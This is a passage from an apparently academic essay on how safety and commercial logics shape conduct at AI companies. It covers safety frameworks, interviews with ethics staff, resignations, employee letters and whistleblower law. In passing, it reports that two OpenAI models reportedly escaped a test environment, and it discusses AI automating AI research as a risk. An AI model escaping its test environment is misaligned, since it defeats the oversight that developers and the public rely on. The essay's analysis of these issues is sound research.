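Strauss and colleagues attribute corporate priorities both to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that treats the model itself as a possible source of catastrophe. The second cause belongs to safety logic, since someone who fears that a model could do great harm on its own will naturally study it before release. The concentration on alignment and testing therefore can't show which logic set the agenda. Safety also made up a larger share of papers at the companies (16%) than at the universities (12%), although the category includes reliability work that customers want anyway.

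Companies also may not publish all their research. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. They also point out that detailed records of how people use a product could expose a company to lawsuits. A developer might study persuasion and publish nothing, so the lack of a paper is weak evidence that nobody did the research.

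### From text to conduct

Stelling and colleagues describe one case in which xAI did not follow its written commitments. The company had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of cyber capabilities. The final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds. xAI still scored 75% for its commitments to disclose risks to the public.

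One broken promise doesn't show how often companies break them. Outsiders notice a missing model card more easily than a promise that staff kept, and a company may do more than it has written down. To infer conduct from a document, a researcher has to work out how the text would affect a particular person's choices, such as those of the engineer with the water-plant finding.

A safety framework could bind a company if it stated how often a model may fail to refuse a dangerous request. Staff could then measure the rate, and a manager who launched a model above the limit would have to break the rule openly. None of the 12 frameworks set a measurable threshold of this kind for safeguards against misuse. Law can make a framework more binding. California's SB-53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as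 a violation. If staff followed the framework only where a fine was possible, the law would explain their conduct better than a safety logic would. A researcher could test this by checking whether staff also kept promises that the law doesn't cover.

A company document too vague to bind anyone can still give the engineer an argument. The drug court staff often argued from a colleague's logic, and a published safety commitment suits this approach because customers and journalists can read it too. She could tell the head of product that a launch on 1 June would make the company's own policy look false. This might work even if the company had adopted the policy purely for its reputation. When managers borrow the language of safety, their staff can hold them to it, so a hijacked logic could gradually become a hybrid one.

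A framework is more useful to staff when its wording is precise. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind described a worrying level of AI-driven research partly through an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 mentions only a substantial acceleration from historical rates. An employee who measured a doubling could have cited that example under version 2.0, but under version 3.0 she would first have to persuade others that a doubling is "substantial".

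A document may also do neither. If nobody at the launch meeting has read the framework, or if every duty in it applies "as appropriate", the engineer will probably file her result for later without citing the framework. The document can still reassure customers and regulators, as Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling would predict.

Revisions can help show which of these effects a text has. When a company rewrites a commitment but leaves pay and reporting lines alone, a researcher with access could compare the concerns staff raised, and what happened to launch dates, before and after the change. If staff stopped raising a concern once the sentence supporting it was removed, the sentence had probably helped them raise it. The comparison would mislead if managers cut the sentence because they had already lost interest in the subject, so the researcher would also need to know who asked for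 the change and when.

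## Interviews with staff responsible for AI ethics

Few outsiders can watch from inside a company as it changes a safety commitment, but researchers can ask its staff about their work. They have mostly interviewed people responsible for "ethics", which at technology companies covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. These employees follow a safety logic in a broad sense. Most of the interviews below took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the industry hadn't yet sold general-purpose models to the public on a large scale.

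### Ethics owners

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) uses the term "ethics owners" for employees who are formally or informally responsible for ethics across a company's products. In corporate jargon, the "owner" of a project oversees it across the whole organisation. The paper draws on interviews with 17 people from well-known technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Fifteen had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs, and two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody. Most had a background in computer science. The paper also draws on the researchers' own fieldwork, including meetings where ethics owners compared their experiences.

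One of the 17, who worked for a company that sells software to other businesses, turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic clients. She also looked for ways to reconcile the clicks that bring in revenue with what was good for users. Nearly all the interviewees said their jobs existed because of outside pressure, which had grown after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data for political advertising. Their employers wanted them to respond to critics of the industry's basic assumptions while working under those assumptions themselves.

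Companies didn't know where to put ethics owners. Legal, policy, research and content moderation teams already did similar work, and an ethics owner could report either to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technical officer, or to an outward-facing one, such as the chief legal counsel. The choice probably affects whether colleagues treat a concern as a design fault or as a liability. One interviewee thought that as companies matured, responsibility for ethics moved from engineering managers who acted for ethical reasons to boards and lawyers who wanted to avoid risk.

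### Three logics of the technology industry

Metcalf and colleagues identified three beliefs that justified most of what these companies did, and called them logics. Each turned an ethical question into one the company already knew how to handle.

Under meritocracy, people treat success as proof of ability and expect that ability to carry over to other problems. Engineers can therefore dismiss a possible harm if they judge it unrealistic. Companies that reason this way favour training, checklists and codes of conduct, which help individuals make good decisions. When a product does harm, managers can blame the individual who decided badly without changing the organisation.

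Technological solutionism is the belief that technology can solve any problem, including the ones it caused. It leads staff to look for a toolkit or procedure that will settle the ethics of a product. A senior management consultant told the researchers that a company wouldn't have a problem with its AI if it had curated its data properly and checked it for fairness. Emanuel Moss later objected, in a talk covered by Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), that many of the most persistent harms come from products that work as intended. For instance, if a government buys a face-recognition system to track protesters, better data will only make it more effective.

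Under market fundamentalism, people trust the market to recognise and reward the best ideas, so ethics owners propose only what won't hurt revenue. A research leader said that if a process adds no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". An executive worried about losing ground to rivals by following rules that didn't officially exist. Some interviewees also mentioned the duty to maximise value for shareholders, which many in business regard as an ethical duty in itself, so for them the conflict was partly between two moral obligations.

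Only market fundamentalism clearly corresponds to one of the seven institutional orders. Meritocracy resembles a professional logic because it treats expertise as a personal quality, but no outside association sets its standards. Solutionism looks more like an ideology than a logic. Metcalf and colleagues say that the three reinforce each other and are hard to separate. This makes their account difficult to refute, because an ethics checklist could be evidence for any of the three.

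Their account is still useful because it shows that commerce isn't the only obstacle. Solutionism could redirect ethics work even at a laboratory that sold nothing. It could also help some safety staff, because at a frontier developer an engineer with a strong technical record and a numerical test result probably gets a better hearing than a social scientist with an argument about fairness.

### Two pitfalls

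Metcalf and colleagues warned that ethics procedures could make matters worse. One danger was that ethical mishaps would come to seem normal, as Vaughan found with deviance at NASA. When executives treat ethics as a business risk, they decide how much legal, financial or reputational damage the company can accept, and harms within that limit become normal. NASA had at least clearly defined some risks as intolerable, such as loss of life, whereas the technology companies had no such formal limit. The comparison is plausible, but Vaughan followed one flaw through years of documents, and Metcalf and colleagues trace no such case. Frontier developers have since written safety frameworks that name some unacceptable outcomes, though rarely in a form that staff can measure.

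They called the other danger blinkered isomorphism. Isomorphism is sociologists' term for how organisations in the same field grow alike. Technology companies copied one another's responses to public scandals, so they also shared one another's blind spots. Companies rarely talked about products they had decided not to launch, and outsiders had no way to learn how someone had stopped one. The essay isn't entirely consistent here, since it first describes companies as preoccupied with public failures and later as publicising their successes and playing down their failures. Either way, the ordinary case in which an employee raised a concern and her colleagues acted on it goes unreported. According to Stanford HAI, some ethics owners were already sharing such cases at semi-secret gatherings, and Moss wanted regular meetings where employees could talk without clearance from the press department.

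### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked for the everyday obstacles behind these beliefs. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at industry events in 2022. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The ethics workers, identified by pseudonyms, described most colleagues on product teams as agreeable, but said problems began when they asked for something that took time.

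Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers control the time and money available before those dates. If nobody has set aside funds to relabel a dataset or test a model for fairness, ethics workers have to ask for money from the product's budget. Teams often consulted them after training the model and shortly before releasing it, when any serious change meant a delay. Sam, who had worked at a large company, recalled that nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams said they had no time because they had to get to launch. Ethics workers consulted this late can propose only small fixes, so a harm can go unaddressed without anyone deciding that it is acceptable.

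Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought earlier contact would prevent most of the resentment, and wondered why teams came so late. Ali and colleagues suggest that product and ethics work stay apart because they follow separate logics. A simpler explanation is that an early review takes time and most teams were free to skip it.

Metrics affect what staff do because they affect careers. Companies choose "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and tend to evaluate people by how much they contribute to them. A week spent on a fairness problem usually contributes nothing. Ethics workers therefore tried to develop their own metrics, with limited success. When they recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer in law or research.

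James, a doctoral student, interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence, so the company continued to favour engagement. Like the Thiokol engineers who couldn't quantify the effect of cold on the O-rings, he had to prove the danger in numbers, though nobody had to prove that continuing was safe.

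James also had three bosses in three months. Many software companies often reorganise teams as part of Agile development, a style of management built on small tasks, fast releases and changes of direction. He couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried, so he had little chance of avoiding their mistakes. Reorganisations probably hurt ethics workers more than product managers, because ethics workers have little formal authority and depend on allies they spent months winning over. This can happen even if nobody intends it or holds a commercial view of ethics.

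Ordinary incentives could explain much of this behaviour. People whose promotions depend on user numbers will work on user numbers, whatever they accept as a good reason. Incentives explain two details less well. Some product teams assumed that a fairness fix would make their model less accurate, although Dave, who worked in trust and safety, didn't find that his suggestions had this effect. The engineers who asked for a target score seem to have been willing to meet one, but they couldn't act on a concern until someone turned it into a number. Changing their bonuses wouldn't directly alter either way of thinking. This is modest evidence that logics affect behaviour, and it comes from ethics workers describing other people's thoughts.

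### What staff do, and why the risk is theirs

Since they couldn't give orders, the ethics workers had to persuade. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, rarely used the words "ethics" or "fairness" with product teams because she considered them loaded. She offered to help the teams make a better product instead. Dave found out who had influence on a team before he presented his results. Ayesha, another doctoral student, said she had to ask engineers for help, but not too often.

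They also spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. This is sensible for one person with limited time, but it leaves the least scrutiny for indifferent teams, which may need it most.

Some staff probably keep quiet, though the interviews contain only indirect evidence of this. Sam said being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed people who work in software. Of 123 respondents who reported ethical issues in their software, 75 (61%) felt their opinions on such issues were valued. Of the 122 who answered a question about sharing their views with more senior colleagues, 23 said they rarely or never did so. Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues. The survey covers software in general, and someone who never approaches senior staff may have resolved the issue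 with a peer.

Other staff leave. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at an earlier company, quit because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before or after a launch, and would then have to act as a whistleblower with no protection. He thought it unreasonable to make people deliver that kind of news when they were often too junior to make the decision.

The risk falls on individuals because most of these companies hadn't made objections part of a routine. Someone who finds a fault during a required review is doing her job, but if no review was required, she is choosing to delay her colleagues, and they may remember it when she is up for promotion. Saying nothing is also risky because, under the meritocratic view that Metcalf and colleagues describe, a later scandal counts as the failure of whoever should have noticed the problem.

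Ali and colleagues found that the strain was often worse for people from marginalised backgrounds. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that many of the most committed ethics workers had experienced discrimination themselves, which made it harder for them to ignore a problem. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) says Google fired her, but notes that Google says it accepted her resignation. The interviews are good evidence that staff fear for their careers, but they don't show how often speaking up damages a career, because one famous case can frighten many people who have never suffered retaliation.

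A few interviewees worked at companies that had begun to require an impact assessment early in development. If the assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Every team then answers the same questions, so no individual has to take it on themselves to raise concerns. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) asked practitioners which organisational structures helped or hindered responsible AI, which ones they would like to have, and how a company could move from its current structures to those. The answers are a good guide to what practitioners lack, but they can't show that the preferred structures would work. A review committee that faces the same launch date, for example, might approve everything.

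### Is "a better product" a surrender?

When Kate presents fairness as product quality, she may be using commercial aims to advance ethical ones. She may also be accepting that only commercial reasons count.

A voice assistant that misunderstands people with certain accents is both unfair to them and a poor product. A product manager who pays for better training data to please customers also reduces the unfairness, and the people who can now use the assistant benefit whatever her motives. For defects like this, the relation between commercial and ethical aims is facilitative.

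The argument fails when a product works well and still does harm. Several people Ali and colleagues interviewed described cases where the right solution was to leave AI out of a feature, which is hard to present as an improvement to the model. James faced a similar problem, because slowing the platform down would have made it worse by the company's measure. Ethics owners can make another commercial argument, that harm exposes the company to lawsuits and bad publicity. Jacob Metcalf said in the 2020 talk that they found it easier to argue for limiting a product's harms than for adding something that would benefit users. But the risk argument also fails if the people harmed are unlikely to sue or attract attention.

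The ethics worker's next step is more informative than her choice of words. If the quality argument fails and she tries another, she is borrowing a colleague's reasons, as staff did in McPherson and Sauder's drug court. If she drops the concern, or stops looking for problems that she can't present as defects, commercial logic determines which harms the company considers. Presenting a concern as a quality problem is therefore facilitative for particular defects, but commercial logic dominates in a company where no other argument works. Ali and colleagues describe the tactic in more detail than its results, so their interviews can't show how often staff who used it gave up.

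The tactic could also gradually change what people mean by quality. An ethics consultant whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed insisted that running code isn't enough to make a product work, and that its makers have to understand its effects on society. If product teams came to agree, their release checklists would include harms to people who aren't customers, such as the households the water plant supplies. A researcher could look for such items and check whether anyone had delayed a release because of them.

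### Engineers and the harm they can imagine

Ethics owners have less persuading to do if engineers already worry about harm. *Bright and Dark Imagining*, by Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues, examined when engineers worry about harm. In 2018 and 2019 the researchers interviewed 64 people who developed AI and five executives. None of the organisations had established practices for dealing with the consequences of AI, so developers had to work out their own.

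| | Bright imagining | Dark imagining |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A surprising result during technical work | A surprise from users or from people outside the field |
| View of the technology | Almost magical and hard to understand | A machine that people can explain and control |
| Who should deal with harm | Regulators, ethicists or managers | The people who build it |
| Effect on the work | General rules around the project | Limits built into the design |

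About half of the developers mostly imagined bright futures and about 30% mostly imagined dark ones, though many did both. A developer who imagined a bright future might refuse all military projects or want every system to have an off switch, and then work on his ideas without further restrictions. Jack, who modelled how proteins fit together, said that if he let moral issues influence him, he might not be working in the field.

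Josh, who was writing control software for a healthcare robot, saw fear in users' eyes the first time he tested it with them. His priority shifted from accuracy and performance to making the robot easy for them to deal with. Christopher was working on software that counted pedestrians and cyclists, and became concerned when he realised it could miss a child on a scooter or a person in a wheelchair.

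In the language of constellations, bright imagining supports a segmenting relation that separates technical work from ethics. The developers leave harm to specialists who, judging by the interviews with ethics workers, often lacked the authority to deal with it. Dark imagining brings technical and ethical concerns into the same design decision.

The study suggests that meeting users can change developers' priorities, an influence that explanations based on pay or law would miss. Josh's new priority came from meeting a user, and nothing in his account suggests that his salary or legal duties had changed. But the developers were recalling their own careers, and someone who is already worried may notice fear that a colleague would overlook. Companies could test the idea by randomly choosing which engineers attend sessions with users. This would be harder at a frontier developer, because a general-purpose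 model has millions of uses and the people at greatest risk may never use it.

### Companies where values did guide conduct

Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025) reached a much more positive conclusion in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*. They interviewed 30 employees of five technology businesses in the UK between June 2021 and March 2022. Most knew their company's values well and said they used them daily. The researchers call such values "enacted", as opposed to values a company merely states.

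One employee said he could phone a colleague he hadn't worked with for two years and expect help, however busy the colleague was. Another said that people constantly questioned the company's decisions and weren't afraid to. According to one interviewee, recruits from big American technology firms could struggle because they wanted to push their own big ideas, and the culture had "antibodies" against that.

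This finding is compatible with the ethics workers' accounts because the values involved were different. The values shared by the five companies concerned teamwork, challenging the status quo and putting the customer first. Putting the customer first is close to a commercial value, and teamwork seldom threatens a launch. One interviewee said that the values were about how people behaved and worked together, not about sales targets and deadlines. That sounds like a segmenting relation, in which values govern how staff behave and targets govern what they produce. None of the examples that Maile and colleagues quote involves a company giving up revenue or moving a release date to prevent harm.

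The interviewees also worked in different areas, including engineering, senior management, marketing, human resources, sales and procurement, but nobody's job was to object to products. Several said that someone who didn't share the company's values wouldn't stay, so people who disliked them may already have left. Two interviewees were openly sceptical. A recent graduate called the values "corporate garb" with little behind them, and the founder of one company also considered them corporate.

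Staff's belief in their employer's values is also weak evidence that those values affect what staff do. Ryan and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Orr and Davis, who interviewed 21 AI practitioners from companies, the public sector and universities. The practitioners couldn't recite or describe their organisations' ethics codes but were certain that their organisations behaved ethically. They first checked whether an action was legal, and many said that ethics came second. The law therefore explains more of what these practitioners did than a safety logic does.

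The UK study shows that a value can affect daily conduct when senior people follow it and colleagues notice violations. "Challenge the status quo" would be particularly useful at an AI developer if staff could apply it to launch dates. An engineer who had watched colleagues question smaller decisions without penalty would have some reason to think she could question a launch date too.

### What newer studies add

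Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, all published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, their work on it had become more professional and routine, and companies used more toolkits, guidelines and documentation. Ethics reviews that depended on one persuasive employee in 2019 may now be a regular step in some companies. But practitioners often still lacked training, expertise and support from their organisations, problems that also came up in the older interviews.

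The review has some limits as a record of change. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies of the kind they reviewed. Most of the research relies on what people say about their work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. Maile and colleagues mention that the largest technology companies have since laid off many people from their ethics teams. These layoffs don't necessarily contradict the review, because companies can make ethics a routine duty for product staff while employing fewer specialists.

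For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people with product management jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. All of them used generative AI in their daily work or were building it into products. The product managers saw themselves as guardrails who upheld standards set by senior leaders and didn't rely on ethical authority of their own. Ethics workers had described product managers as powerful, and earlier studies had portrayed them as gatekeepers who decide whether a product ships.

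The staff interviewed could do some things without the organisation's backing, such as reviewing a product with their team or protecting personal data, but they needed it for audits and for delaying releases. Where leaders were committed and the company had principles for AI, some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely.

The figure of fourteen may be a ratio of odds, which is what the researchers' method, logistic regression, normally produces. If so, it could describe a practice that rose from 20% of product managers to 78%, which is only about four times as common. The respondents also described both their companies and themselves, and people who like their employer may rate both too favourably. The result still fits what the ethics workers said about leadership, but it doesn't show whether committed leaders change what staff regard as a good reason or simply reward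 different behaviour.

Together, the studies suggest that many people in these companies think somebody else decides. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that product managers held the power, while product managers told Smith and colleagues that they followed their leaders. Morgan, a former ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would defend her team when it got in the way of a launch, because leaders had no incentive to. Leaders may really hold the power, but believing this is also convenient for everyone below them. Smith and colleagues found that people did less when responsibility seemed to be spread around.

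### Who agreed to talk

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded. The low participation could bias the findings in either direction, because people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a researcher, but those with the most serious grievances may have signed the strictest agreements.

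Maile and colleagues recruited their interviewees with the companies' help. They first presented the project to each firm and met human resources staff or senior directors, then relied on contacts inside the firms to reach employees. They promised anonymity and asked for people of different ranks, but they acknowledge that questions about values and strengths of character may have encouraged positive answers. Their interviewees' employers had agreed to the research, whereas people in the other study talked despite their employers' caution. That difference alone could make the other study's findings more negative, even if the companies were the same.

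Frontier developers are likely to be harder to study, both because they guard technical secrets that rivals want and because there are so few of them that a reader might recognise an anonymous employee from her job and one anecdote. Researchers can protect her by removing such details, but readers then can't compare her account with the company's public record.

Interviewing mainly ethics staff creates a different problem, because they often describe decisions that other people made and may not know the reasons for them. When an ethics worker reports that a product manager had no time for her, the manager may have had a contract to fulfil, or may have considered her concern and found it weak. Ali and colleagues did interview one director outside the field, whom they call Siva. He said he had never needed the fairness team because his company reviewed launches and had metrics for them, and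 he denied ever noticing an ethical problem near a launch. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

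## What staff at frontier developers say and do in public

Researchers who build frontier models describe a more open atmosphere than the ethics workers did. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits and other businesses.

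Twenty of the 25 participants considered this automation one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Everyone currently at a frontier company said it was regularly discussed at work and that management encouraged this. One was impressed that leaders raised the concerns themselves. The academics had often given the subject little thought, and one said that a colleague who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

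In ten of the same interviews, participants mentioned financial pressure to sell such systems to the public, and in twelve they mentioned the competitive advantage of keeping them inside the company, so commercial logic could support either decision. Participants raised the conflict between commercial incentives and safety as a separate concern in only three interviews.

A company gives up less by allowing open discussion than by granting what the ethics workers wanted, which was time before a launch. None of the remarks that Field and colleagues quote describes a discussion that changed a release or a budget. Talking about this risk also fits both the safety and the commercial logic, because someone who predicts that AI will soon do AI research describes both a danger and something investors would pay for. The more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate.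 Open talk about a flaw in a product due out next month would be better evidence of a safety logic.

The sample is also unusual, since about one in seven of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or professional contacts. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities to work there. The contrast may therefore reflect who takes the job more than what the companies do.

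### Exit, voice and loyalty

People who speak under their own names take a larger risk than those to whom Field and colleagues promised anonymity. The economist Albert Hirschman offered a way to sort what they do. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes them slower to leave and more likely to complain first.

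A customer whose café starts serving bad coffee can go elsewhere or complain to the owner. If she leaves without complaining, the owner loses a sale and doesn't learn why. He is more likely to listen to a complaint when he thinks she might leave. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave early, which deprives an organisation of its best critics.

A researcher who resigns from an AI company still lives in the world its models affect. Hirschman saw that people who can't escape an organisation's effects by leaving may stay longer as things get worse, because they expect it to do more harm without them.

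These categories describe what staff do without explaining why. A researcher can resign because a rival offers more money, and someone can sign a letter because their manager did. The reasons people give indicate which logic they appeal to, but whether they acted when they stood to lose something by it is better evidence of their motives.

### Four resignations

Jan Leike helped lead the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future, more capable systems. He resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He was directly contrasting safety logic with commercial logic. He also said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research, a dispute over resources much like the ethics workers' requests for money from a product's budget.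 Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so he was evidently objecting to OpenAI's priorities and not to frontier development as such.

Mrinank Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic until 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, which he republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues' kindness and integrity and listed work that had succeeded, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company deployed. He also wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't specify the pressures, and said he had noticed the same difficulty in himself and in wider society. He appeals mainly to personal integrity, which is closer to a value than to an institutional logic.

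Sharma had raised his concerns inside the company before resigning. He mentions two internal documents that explain them more fully, one of them about transparency and accountability inside the company. Confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing either document, so outsiders can't tell whether he meant launch dates, demanding customers or something else. An OpenAI researcher who resigned at about the same time was more specific about commercial incentives. According to Scripps News, she argued that selling ads based on users' data would give the company a reason to influence their behaviour in ways nobody yet understands.

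Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) gives by far the most detail about conduct inside a company. In January 2026 Turner, a research scientist, objected to Google selling cloud services to US immigration agencies. He then tried to stop a contract that would let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for any lawful purpose, which he feared would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

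Turner started by posting in a company discussion channel, where one message received more than 125 heart reactions. He understood that Google discouraged organising there, so he noted who had reacted and approached them privately. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. During his holidays, Turner wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules and sent them to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff. Their subordinates seemed keen but told him a response would take months, and the senior staff stopped answering. Google signed the contract in April.

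Turner had guessed that Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit but would care a great deal if Dean threatened to. This is Hirschman's point about the café owner, except that the threat depends on the critic's commercial value. Turner also saw that a group's threat could fail if managers offered a few members large bonuses to stay, because the rest, unsure of one another, would probably stay too. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon. Turner doesn't know whether Dean threatened to resign over Google's contract, but he infers from its weak terms that Dean never did.

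Turner appeals to earlier promises. Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's AI principles of the same year ruled out weapons work until the company removed that prohibition in 2025. A public pledge among peers belongs to the professional and community strands of safety logic. In a shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that society can't rely on such people to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, which would bring in the state.

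But in this case the state was also the customer. After Anthropic refused similar terms, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Turner thinks fear of the administration partly explains why senior people at Google and elsewhere did so little. If he is right, state coercion may explain Google's decision as well as commercial logic does. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the contract requires people to oversee Google's AI if the Pentagon uses it in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but Turner says the wording is only "should not" and is not binding.

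Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems. Here he appeals to public authority, the state strand of safety logic.

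He reported little about conduct and was mostly making a forecast. He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would "cut corners". He also said that his colleagues see the danger but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. They justify their work with the argument that a developer must compete in order to make AI safe. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped them do so.

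Of the four, Leike and Turner describe specific requests that went unmet. Turner's account is easier to check because he gives dates, documents and names, though the people he criticises might remember events differently.

### Letters and petitions

Someone who signs a letter with hundreds of colleagues is harder to single out than someone who resigns. Staff at frontier developers have written several joint letters, which differ in how many people signed and who the signatories wanted to take action.

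| Letter or petition | Date | Signatories | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn about Advanced AI | June 2024 | 13 | AI companies |
| Petition to Jeff Dean | February 2026 | About 250 | Google's chief scientist |
| Letter against classified contracts | April 2026 | More than 600 | Google's chief executive |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | More than 1,100 at launch | US government |

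Thirteen people signed "A Right to Warn". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

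Two years later, signing a letter about AI risk had become respectable. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The signatories wanted the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

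An employee who signs a letter her employer endorses isn't using voice against her employer. But the letter addresses the argument Coxon heard from his colleagues. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster rival, but it would lose much less if every company slowed down together. Safety and commerce would conflict less under a common limit, so a signatory could follow either logic. A sceptic would add that leading companies stand to gain from a rule that slows everyone. Their conduct before any such rule exists is more informative than their signatures, and the training pauses of 2026 are one source of evidence.

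The Google petitions are better evidence of a safety logic, because the signatories opposed a contract their employer wanted. The petitions did not stop the contract, but they may have had some effect on the Pentagon. Turner cites a *New York Times* report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic and partly because staff protests had made Google drop a military contract in 2018.

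That earlier protest, over the Pentagon's Project Maven, would be harder to repeat. A Google researcher told Fortune (2026) that employees find it harder to push back as automation reduces headcounts across the industry. There may be as many people with strong views as before, but they have less bargaining power. Nolan (2026) reported that in May 2026, Google DeepMind's UK staff began trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI developer. A union could give ordinary staff some of the leverage that Turner thought only a star like Dean had.

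### What speaking costs

Much of the pay at AI companies comes as equity, which employees earn in stages. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up that equity makes it unlikely that he was promoting Anthropic, but he had worked there for only four months and still holds equity in OpenAI. Someone with several years of shares could have far more to gain by staying silent before a stock-market listing. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to go public.

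In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI employees had to accept a lifelong ban on criticising the company or risk losing their vested equity, which they had already earned. Even mentioning the agreement could break it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company then told former staff that it would not enforce the terms, and removed them from its exit papers.

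"A Right to Warn" appeared less than two weeks later, with several former OpenAI employees among the named signatories. If more of them spoke because speaking had become less risky, while their convictions stayed the same, that would favour incentives over logics. The timing doesn't prove this, because Leike's resignation and the reporting on the agreements had drawn attention to the issue in the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had earlier refused to sign the exit agreement, when he expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. Money can't explain his decision, although it can explain why his former colleagues kept quiet.

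Even without non-disparagement terms, which restrict opinions, confidentiality agreements still restrict the information staff can share. Sharma's unpublished documents show the effect. He could say publicly that his employer faced pressure to set aside what matters, but not what the pressure was. The public therefore hears general warnings from people who may have something specific to say.

California's SB-53 has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the employer's activities pose a substantial danger through catastrophic risk or that it has broken the act. Large developers must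 also offer an anonymous internal channel, and they can be fined for violating their own safety frameworks.

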